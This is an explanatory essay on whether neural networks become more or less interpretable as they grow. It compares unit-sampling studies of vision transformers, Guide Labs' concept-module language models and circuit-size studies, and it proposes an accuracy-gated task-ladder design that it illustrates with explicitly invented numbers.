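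The study tested six vision transformers. Four were foundation models, which are trained on very large general datasets for many uses. The other two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. ViT-B is the same size as the foundation models and had the highest clicking score (86, against 71 to 80 for the foundation models). Only ViT-S and ViT-B allow a clean comparison of size. The larger ViT-B did better on clicking (86 against 80.3), participants agreed slightly more on its descriptions (0.519 against 0.493), and the two models' descriptions fitted the images equally well. This hints that size may help when the images are fixed, but it comes from only one pair of networks.

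Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't correlate with performance, but their data don't support a claim that strong. They tested six networks, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Their correlations between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, about the same as the automated study found across 835 networks, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

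### What a random sample of units leaves out

Sampling units resembles testing each network on its own set of tasks, because the units in each test come from the network being tested. The sample can include units that serve an ability only the larger network has, even if no one knew of that ability beforehand. But units in one network have no obvious counterparts in another, so there is no shared set of units. If a larger network scores lower, we can't tell whether it represents the same things less cleanly or represents additional things that are harder to interpret.

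New abilities may also have little effect on the average score. Suppose a larger network uses 5% of its units for a new ability, and people can only guess about those units but score 85% on the rest. The average falls from 85% to about 83%, a drop far too small for a study designed to detect 10-point differences. If the ability takes up only 1% of the units, a random sample of 84 will contain none of them about 43% of the time. Scoring every unit would ensure that they are included, but the average would still barely change. Across the 835 networks, the best units scored about the same, and most of the differences came from the worst units, some of which scored close to chance. The share of unreadable units is therefore probably more informative than the average.

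The larger limitation is that understanding individual units doesn't explain a network's behaviour. If people can see that a unit responds to dogs' ears, they still don't know which later units use its output or whether the network needs it to recognise a dog. Every unit could be interpretable while the circuits connecting them were too complicated to follow. Even what a unit responds to may be less clear than a score of 80% implies, because the standard trial uses only the most extreme images. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply in both networks they tested. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance.

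### Language models with 33,000 named concepts

In August 2026, Guide Labs reported the opposite trend in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company builds interpretable language models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they scale well.

Its researchers first built a library of concepts. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label passages of text with them. They then put a "concept module" just before the last layer of each language model. It rebuilds the model's internal state as a sum of three parts:

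$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ combines the vectors of the named concepts that are active, $\hat u$ does the same for a much larger set of "unknown" concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the last layer is linear, the logit of any token $y$ is exactly the sum of $\hat k^\top W_y$, $\hat u^\top W_y$ and $\varepsilon^\top W_y$, where $W_y$ is the vector that turns the internal state into that token's logit.

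They measured four properties of this module, the first three of them on text it hadn't trained on.

The *concept loss* is the module's error in detecting named concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, not individual tokens, so the researchers calculate the probability that concept $c$ appears at least once, $1-\prod_t (1-k_{c,t})$, where $k_{c,t}$ is the concept's activation at token $t$. They compare this probability with the label and average the error over all concepts.

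The *independence loss* measures how much the named and unknown parts vary together. A low value means they carry separate information, as far as a linear measure can detect.

The *concept contribution* is the share of a prediction that doesn't come from the leftover part. If $K$, $U$ and $R$ are the sizes, ignoring sign, of the named, unknown and leftover parts of a token's logit, it is the average over predictions of

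$$\frac{K+U}{K+U+R}$$

For *known concept alignment*, the researchers find the tokens that a named concept's vector promotes most. A language model then rates, from 1 to 5, how well those tokens match the concept's name and description.

### Whether all four improve

The models covered three orders of magnitude of computing power. Some were autoregressive, which means that they predict the next token, and others were diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. For each metric $m$, the researchers fitted a curve against compute $C$:

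$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

where $e$ is the value the metric approaches with unlimited compute. All four metrics improved with compute in both types of model. These curves explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models. A second fit, with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, explained 62% to 94%. The researchers then used the fits from small diffusion models to predict the metrics of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model:

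| Metric | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports that the independence loss was better than predicted. That is true of the first fit, but the second, which describes the small models better, predicted less than half the measured loss. By that standard, the large model did considerably worse than expected. The first fit also has the concept contribution approaching 100%, while the second has it levelling off at about 86%. The improvement looks real over the range they tested, but how far it continues is uncertain.

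Much of the improvement is also expected from larger models, because more compute usually lowers training losses. Training directly minimises the concept loss and the independence loss, and a third training loss raises the concept contribution by pushing the leftover part towards zero. The alignment rating is the most independent test, because training doesn't target it directly, and it comes closest to what people mean by a readable concept. It improved mainly with the amount of training text and depended less on model size than the other metrics did. In the autoregressive models, the number of parameters made almost no difference to it.

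The concept loss is also hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any one passage, so a model can get a low loss by predicting that they are absent. If ten concepts applied to a typical passage (an invented figure), a model that gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,000 would have a loss of about 0.0028. Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002 isn't much lower.

### Why a fixed list works like a fixed task

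Guide Labs used the same concept list for every model, and rightly presents this as an advantage because it makes models of different sizes comparable. But it also makes the study a fixed-task comparison, in which the task is to recognise 33,000 concepts that the researchers chose before training any of the models. The study has no competence gate, so a small model's high concept loss may show only that it is bad at labelling text.

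The concept list also takes up a larger share of a small model. The concept module makes up about 89% of all parameters when the model has 10 million, but only 4% when it has 8 billion. Guide Labs suggests that larger models separate concepts better because they have more room for the list. Part of the trend may therefore come from the list being too big for the smallest models, and the improvement might be smaller if the list grew with the model.

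A large model will also represent things that the list leaves out. The module sends these to the unknown part, which is trained to reconstruct whatever the named concepts miss. None of the four metrics has to get worse as a result. The concept loss and the alignment rating cover only named concepts. The independence loss rises only if the new material overlaps with them, and the concept contribution counts the unknown part as a success.

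Suppose that in a small model 60% of the logit magnitude comes from named concepts, 30% from unknown concepts and 10% from the leftover part, while in a large model the figures are 40%, 52% and 8%. The combined concept contribution rises from 90% to 92%, but the named share falls by a third. For anyone worried about new abilities, the most important question about the result is whether something like this happened. The scaling analysis can't answer it, because it fits only the combined figure and doesn't report the unknown part separately by model size. Guide Labs could presumably separate the two, since the module computes both.

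The studies differ in what they sample, how it was chosen, and what a new ability in a larger model would do to the score:

| Study | What it samples | How the sample is chosen | Effect of a new ability on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, human trials | 84 units per network | At random, within layers the researchers selected | A small drop if the new units are hard to read, or none if the sample misses them |
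| Zimmermann and colleagues, automated | Every unit outside the first and last layers | No sampling, but the researchers decide what counts as a unit | In proportion to the number of new units |
| Colin and colleagues | The features that matter most on 559 images | By importance to each network's predictions on the same images | None, unless the ability helps to classify those images |
| *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* | More than 33,000 named concepts | By Guide Labs, before training | Little or none, because the unknown part absorbs it |

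The opposite conclusions about scale are compatible, even setting aside the differences between vision and language models. Sampling units at random measures each model on its own set of units, so the effect of size can't be separated from the change in the set. A fixed concept list measures the effect of size on those concepts and leaves out everything else. A larger model could represent all 33,000 concepts more cleanly and also gain thousands of features that nobody can name. Its concept metrics would then improve while a random sample of its units became harder to interpret.

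## Designing a comparison that uses both kinds of task set

So far, only Venkatesh has given the same models both kinds of task set, and the two designs gave different results for Pythia's recall of facts. A study designed to use both from the start can measure how much of such a difference comes from the models' size and how much from the tasks. The steps below are based on what worked and what went wrong in the individual cases, and no published study seems to follow all of them.

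1. Write down the question before choosing tasks. The shared set answers a question about size alone, while a question about new abilities needs the hardest tasks that the largest model can do.
2. Build a ladder, meaning variants of one task that run from easy to hard. With a single task, a model either passes or fails, but a ladder shows where each model drops out.
3. Fix the prompts, the wrong answers and all the thresholds before looking at any circuit, and keep some prompts back for the final test. Otherwise researchers tend to drift towards prompts that their tool handles well.
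4. Test every model on every rung, even rungs it will probably fail. Accuracy takes little compute to measure, and assumptions about what small models can't do go out of date.
5. Apply the same competence gate to every model. A looser gate for the small ones would fill their rows with mechanisms that barely work.
6. Measure circuits rung by rung, then average them over the shared set and over each model's own set. Splitting a difference into size and task needs both averages.
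7. Hold every circuit to the same standard of faithfulness, and compare prompts on which the models are about equally confident. A lower standard or a thinner margin can shrink a circuit without making the model easier to explain.
8. Compare each circuit with random parts of the model, and check whether ablating it also breaks unrelated behaviour.
9. Report every combination of model and rung, including the ones where the model failed, the search failed or nobody ran the search.

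### Keeping to one kind of task

The kind of task can change a circuit's size more than a tenfold change in the model's size does. This is a drawback of building a ladder from existing tasks, with arithmetic at the bottom and common-sense questions at the top, although that would be easier. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, a preprint from January 2026, gives the number of transcoder features in circuits for several tasks. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two things a sentence refers to, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

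| Model | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 234 | 423 | 612 |
| Llama-7B | 198 | 312 | 487 | 734 |
| Llama-70B | 347 | 489 | not reported | not reported |

In both Pythia-2.8B and Llama-7B, the HellaSwag circuit is nearly four times as large as the arithmetic circuit. Llama-70B's circuit is 75% larger than Llama-7B's on arithmetic and 57% larger on factual questions.

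These ratios are only rough, because the circuits keep different shares of the full model's accuracy. The arithmetic circuit keeps 97% in GPT-2 Small but only 82% in Llama-70B, and the HellaSwag circuit in Llama-7B keeps 74%. Requiring every circuit to keep 90% would presumably make the Llama circuits even larger.

A worse problem is that the preprint doesn't give the full models' accuracies. It divides the circuit's accuracy by the model's without subtracting chance accuracy. WinoGrande has two options, so if a full model got 60% right, a circuit that only guessed would get 50% and count as preserving 83% of the behaviour. The preprint reports 81% to 86% for this task. The method also leaves out attention heads, which its developers call a critical gap for tasks like WinoGrande. The preprint is therefore some evidence that the kind of task matters a lot, but it doesn't reliably show how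 much.

### Three models on five rungs

All the numbers in this example are invented. The task is to look up a city in a list: "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo. Ann lives in". The lists have 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 people, depending on the rung, and each rung has 200 prompts. A model is right if it gives the correct city a higher logit than the city of one other person on the list, whom the researchers picked in advance. Guessing therefore scores 50% on every rung. The corrupted prompt swaps the two people's cities.

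| Accuracy | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 96% | 85% | 68% | 55% | 51% |
| Medium model | 98% | 93% | 84% | 66% | 54% |
| Large model | 99% | 97% | 92% | 86% | 71% |

With a gate at 80%, the small model passes two rungs, the medium model three and the large model four, so the shared set is the lists of 2 and 5 people. With a gate at 60%, each model passes one more rung, and lists of 10 people join the shared set. The researchers then look for the smallest faithful circuit wherever a model passes. An asterisk marks circuits that count only under the lower gate:

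| Heads in the circuit | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 30 | 14* | empty | empty |
| Medium model | 42 | 32 | 16 | 6* | empty |
| Large model | 46 | 34 | 19 | 9 | 7* |

The averages over the shared set and over each model's own set are:

| Average heads | Shared set, 80% gate | Own set, 80% gate | Shared set, 60% gate | Own set, 60% gate |
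|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 35 | 35 | 28 | 28 |
| Medium model | 37 | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Large model | 40 | 27 | 33 | 23 |

Under either gate, average circuit size grows with model size on the shared task set but falls when each model is measured on its own set. In every column with more than one entry, the larger model has the larger circuit, so the own-set average falls only because the larger models add rungs on which circuits are small. Under the 80% gate, the own-set average is 8 heads lower for the large model than for the small one. This difference is the sum of a size effect of +5 heads and a task-set effect of −13 heads in the large model. The small model has no task-set effect because its own set is the shared set.

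Lowering the gate reduces the small model's shared average from 35 to 28, although none of its circuits changed. The size effect between the small and large models stays at 5, so in this example the conclusion about size doesn't depend on the gate. The comparison uses two gates to check for this dependence and to protect against sampling error. An accuracy of 84% on 200 prompts has a margin of error of about five points, so the medium model might not really pass the 80% gate on lists of 10 people.

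The lower accuracy threshold admits weak mechanisms. If a model solves some prompts and guesses on the rest, with a 50% chance of guessing right, it solves 60% of the prompts at 80% accuracy but only 20% at 60% accuracy.

Three cells stay empty under both gates. The small model gets 55% on lists of 20 people, which is within sampling error of guessing, and neither it nor the medium model can do lists of 40. A gate at 50% would fill these cells, but the numbers would be noise. Only the large model has a circuit for lists of 40, so no design can measure the effect of model size there. Training the small model on many more lists might teach it the task, as raising the frequency of planted tasks did in OLMo models, but the result would then be for a different small model.

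The own-set average also depends on how the researchers space the rungs. If the ladder had a second rung as hard as the lists of 20 people, also with a nine-head circuit, the large model's average under the 80% gate would fall from 27 to 23.4. A study should therefore publish the individual cells along with the averages.

### Blanks in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, has a table of this kind. It tests methods of finding circuits on four models and six tasks. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on it and state the inclusion rule, which is that a model must get at least 75% on a task before anyone scores circuits for that pair. Twelve of the 24 pairs remain:

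| Model | Name tracking | Addition | Subtraction | Colour questions | Easier science | Harder science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | scored | blank | blank | blank | blank | blank |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | scored | blank | blank | scored | blank | blank |
| Gemma-2 2B | scored | blank | blank | scored | scored | blank |
| Llama-3.1 8B | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored |

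The models' own sets contain one, two, three and six tasks, and the shared set contains only name tracking (indirect object identification), which even small models do well. This gives very little basis for comparing model sizes, though it is not a flaw in a benchmark built to compare methods.

A blank here means that the model failed the gate, while a dash means that it passed but a particular method has no score on that task. Studies should mark the two differently, because running the method would replace a dash with a number, but filling a blank would take a better model. The blanks for addition and subtraction cast doubt on the January preprint. GPT-2 Small fails the gate on sums of two numbers with up to two digits, yet the preprint reports that the same model adds numbers modulo 113 with a 49-feature circuit.

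Leaving out whole pairs also discards items that a model gets right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) includes Gemma and Qwen on the harder science questions and separates the questions each model gets right from those it gets wrong. Gemma gets 349 of the 586 public test questions right (60%) and Qwen 315 (54%). Selecting individual items keeps more of a model's own set but also includes lucky guesses. The questions have four options, so if the models guessed at random on every question they couldn't otherwise answer, about 23% of Gemma's correct answers and 29% of Qwen's would be lucky guesses.

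MIB is a good example of how to fix prompts in advance. Its organisers keep a private test set, and participants have to submit their circuits to be scored on it. The private name-tracking prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test sets, so a circuit can't do well by fitting particular names. Some of the sets are small, though. The private test for the colour questions has 50 prompts, so a 75% gate measured on it would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

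*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) is a useful example of how to report exclusions. The researchers wanted to train small transformers to carry out 30 short programs, but used only eight of the programs. They explain that 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs and that one program didn't compile within the time limit. Two sentences like these let readers judge whether the remaining cases are unusual.

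### Faithfulness, margins and controls

MIB's definition of faithfulness avoids the problem with guessing in the January preprint:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit with the rest of the model corrupted, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything corrupted. A circuit that does no better than the fully corrupted model scores 0 on any task.

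A minimum faithfulness such as 80% isn't enough, because a circuit can outperform its model if it omits the parts that work against the right answer. One of MIB's two measures is roughly the average faithfulness of circuits of different sizes, so circuits that matched the model exactly would score about 1. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scores 3.20 for Gemma on name tracking. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), an earlier method beat the paper's new one on this measure, mostly by overshooting the full model's performance. On a measure that penalises distance from the full model in either direction, the earlier method scored 1.0 out of a possible 12 and the new one 9.1. A comparison of model sizes should therefore require faithfulness within a range, say 80% to 120%.

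Even when circuits are compared at equal faithfulness, one can be smaller just because the model's logit difference is small, which may explain Venkatesh's low count for Pythia-6.9B's own facts. In the invented example, suppose the large model's average logit difference is 3.0 on lists of 2 people and 0.8 on lists of 20, and that each head in the circuit adds 0.1 on either length. An 80% faithful circuit then needs 24 heads on the short lists and 7 on the long ones.

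The remedy is again to match the margins, for example by searching only on prompts with a logit difference between 1 and 1.5. But few prompts on a hard rung will have margins that large, and they may be the easiest ones, so the study should report how many are left.

Two controls apply to every circuit. Random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers should be much less faithful than the circuit. The model should also still be able to finish ordinary sentences when researchers ablate the circuit, since otherwise the heads probably matter to everything the model does.

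The empty cells can also serve as a control. The small model is guessing on lists of 40 people, so it has no mechanism there to find. If the search still returns seven or eight heads that meet the standard, the large model's seven-head circuit on the same rung is very weak evidence of a mechanism. Pruning found a small and accurate circuit on Drori's nonsense task, which suggests that the search could easily return such a false positive.

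### The same design in brain imaging

Psychologists face the same choice of tasks when comparing people. According to the neural efficiency hypothesis, brighter people show less brain activity on the same mental task. *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* (Dunst, Benedek and colleagues, 2014) cites a review of 54 studies, of which 29 supported the hypothesis, 16 gave mixed results and 9 found the opposite. The supporting studies typically gave everyone the same tasks, which are easier for brighter people, so the lower activity might only reflect lower difficulty.

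Dunst and colleagues used both designs in one experiment. They scanned 58 people who were completing number series such as "4 8 16 32 64 128 ?". The lower group had an average IQ of 93 and got easy and medium items, while the higher group averaged 123 and got medium and hard ones. The researchers chose the items so that each group should solve about 80% of its easier set and 50% of its harder set. These are the actual solution rates, with average response times:

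| Group | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower IQ (28 people) | 62%, 24 seconds | 48%, 31 seconds | not given |
| Higher IQ (30 people) | not given | 68%, 26 seconds | 45%, 31 seconds |

The scores missed the 80% target, but the groups performed about equally well on items matched in difficulty to each person, and their scans did not differ significantly on those items. On the medium items, which were given to both groups, the right insula was less active in the higher group. In both groups, this region was less active during the number series than during a simple control task, and the drop was larger in the higher group.

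Brain activity differed between the groups only when they worked on the same items, and the evidence for this is weak. The difference appeared in one region, at a statistical threshold that Dunst and colleagues call rather liberal, and would not have been significant after a standard correction for testing the whole brain. A non-significant result in groups of about 30 also doesn't show that activity was equal. An earlier study by Larson and colleagues, which matched a memory task to each person's ability, found that when the task got hard, activity rose in brighter people and fell in average ones.

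The experiment shows that the same items can be near one group's limit and easy for the other, as a shared set can be for a small and a large language model. But the analogy doesn't extend to interpretability, because brain activity measures effort, and a brain that works less hard isn't necessarily easier to explain. The experiment also had no competence gate, and the lower group solved fewer than half of the medium items. Researchers can measure a person's brain activity during a failed attempt, but a circuit for something a model can't do is generally meaningless. Neither group saw all three sets of items. With language models, there is no good reason to leave out the easy items for the large model, because accuracy tests take little compute and models don't get tired.

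### The cost, and ladders that change the algorithm

The invented example needs 15 accuracy tests and, under the lower gate, 12 circuit searches before any controls. Searches on large models take a lot of compute, so Tigges and colleagues left out the two largest Pythia models. The January preprint reports three minutes for an arithmetic circuit in GPT-2 Small and about eight hours for one in Llama-70B. A separate table in the preprint gives 28.4 hours at that scale without explaining the difference, so the figures are rough. At eight hours each, searches on five rungs would take 40 hours for the largest model alone, and every control or repeat would add to that.

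A team with less compute could test every model's accuracy on every rung but search for circuits only on the hardest shared rung and on the hardest rung each model passes. Under the 80% gate, that takes five searches instead of nine. In the example, the circuits have 30, 32 and 34 heads on the hardest shared rung, and 30, 16 and 9 on the hardest rung each model passes. The opposite trends are still visible, but the team would not see how circuit size changes along the ladder.

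A more basic objection is that the model's algorithm, as well as the difficulty, may change from one rung of a ladder to the next. With two people on the list, a model could find Ann's city by suppressing Bob's, much as the inhibition heads do for names. That works less well with 40 people, so the model probably has to find Ann's entry and copy from it. The task-set effect would then include a switch between algorithms, and the average over rungs would mix two mechanisms. A simple check is to test the faithfulness of one rung's circuit on the next rung.

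Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a more general test that doesn't require describing the algorithm. They make variants of a model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. Then they test whether the model's internal states resemble those of its variants more than those of another model. The score is near 1 if the two models are equally similar to the variants, and 0 if the variants always resemble their own model more.

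On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, compared with 0.13 between them. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent, which agrees with what Tigges and colleagues found by hand, even though the larger model's circuit has more parts. The score can also reflect degrees of similarity. In a trial with six hand-built algorithms for one toy task, it was fairly high (0.43) between different algorithms that relied on sorting and almost zero between those and the ones that relied on counting.

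To compare rungs, the test would have to work across tasks within one model. Sun and Toneva tried something like this in GPT-2, comparing how it predicts ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. As they had expected, it was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. The evidence so far comes from models of up to 2.9 billion parameters. The test also needs a circuit that has already been found, so it adds to the work.

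When the algorithm changes at a rung, it is better to keep the rung, mark where the change happens, and report the average circuit size separately on each side of the change. A large model's new abilities may well depend on algorithms that smaller models lack, and a ladder limited to one algorithm would exclude those abilities.
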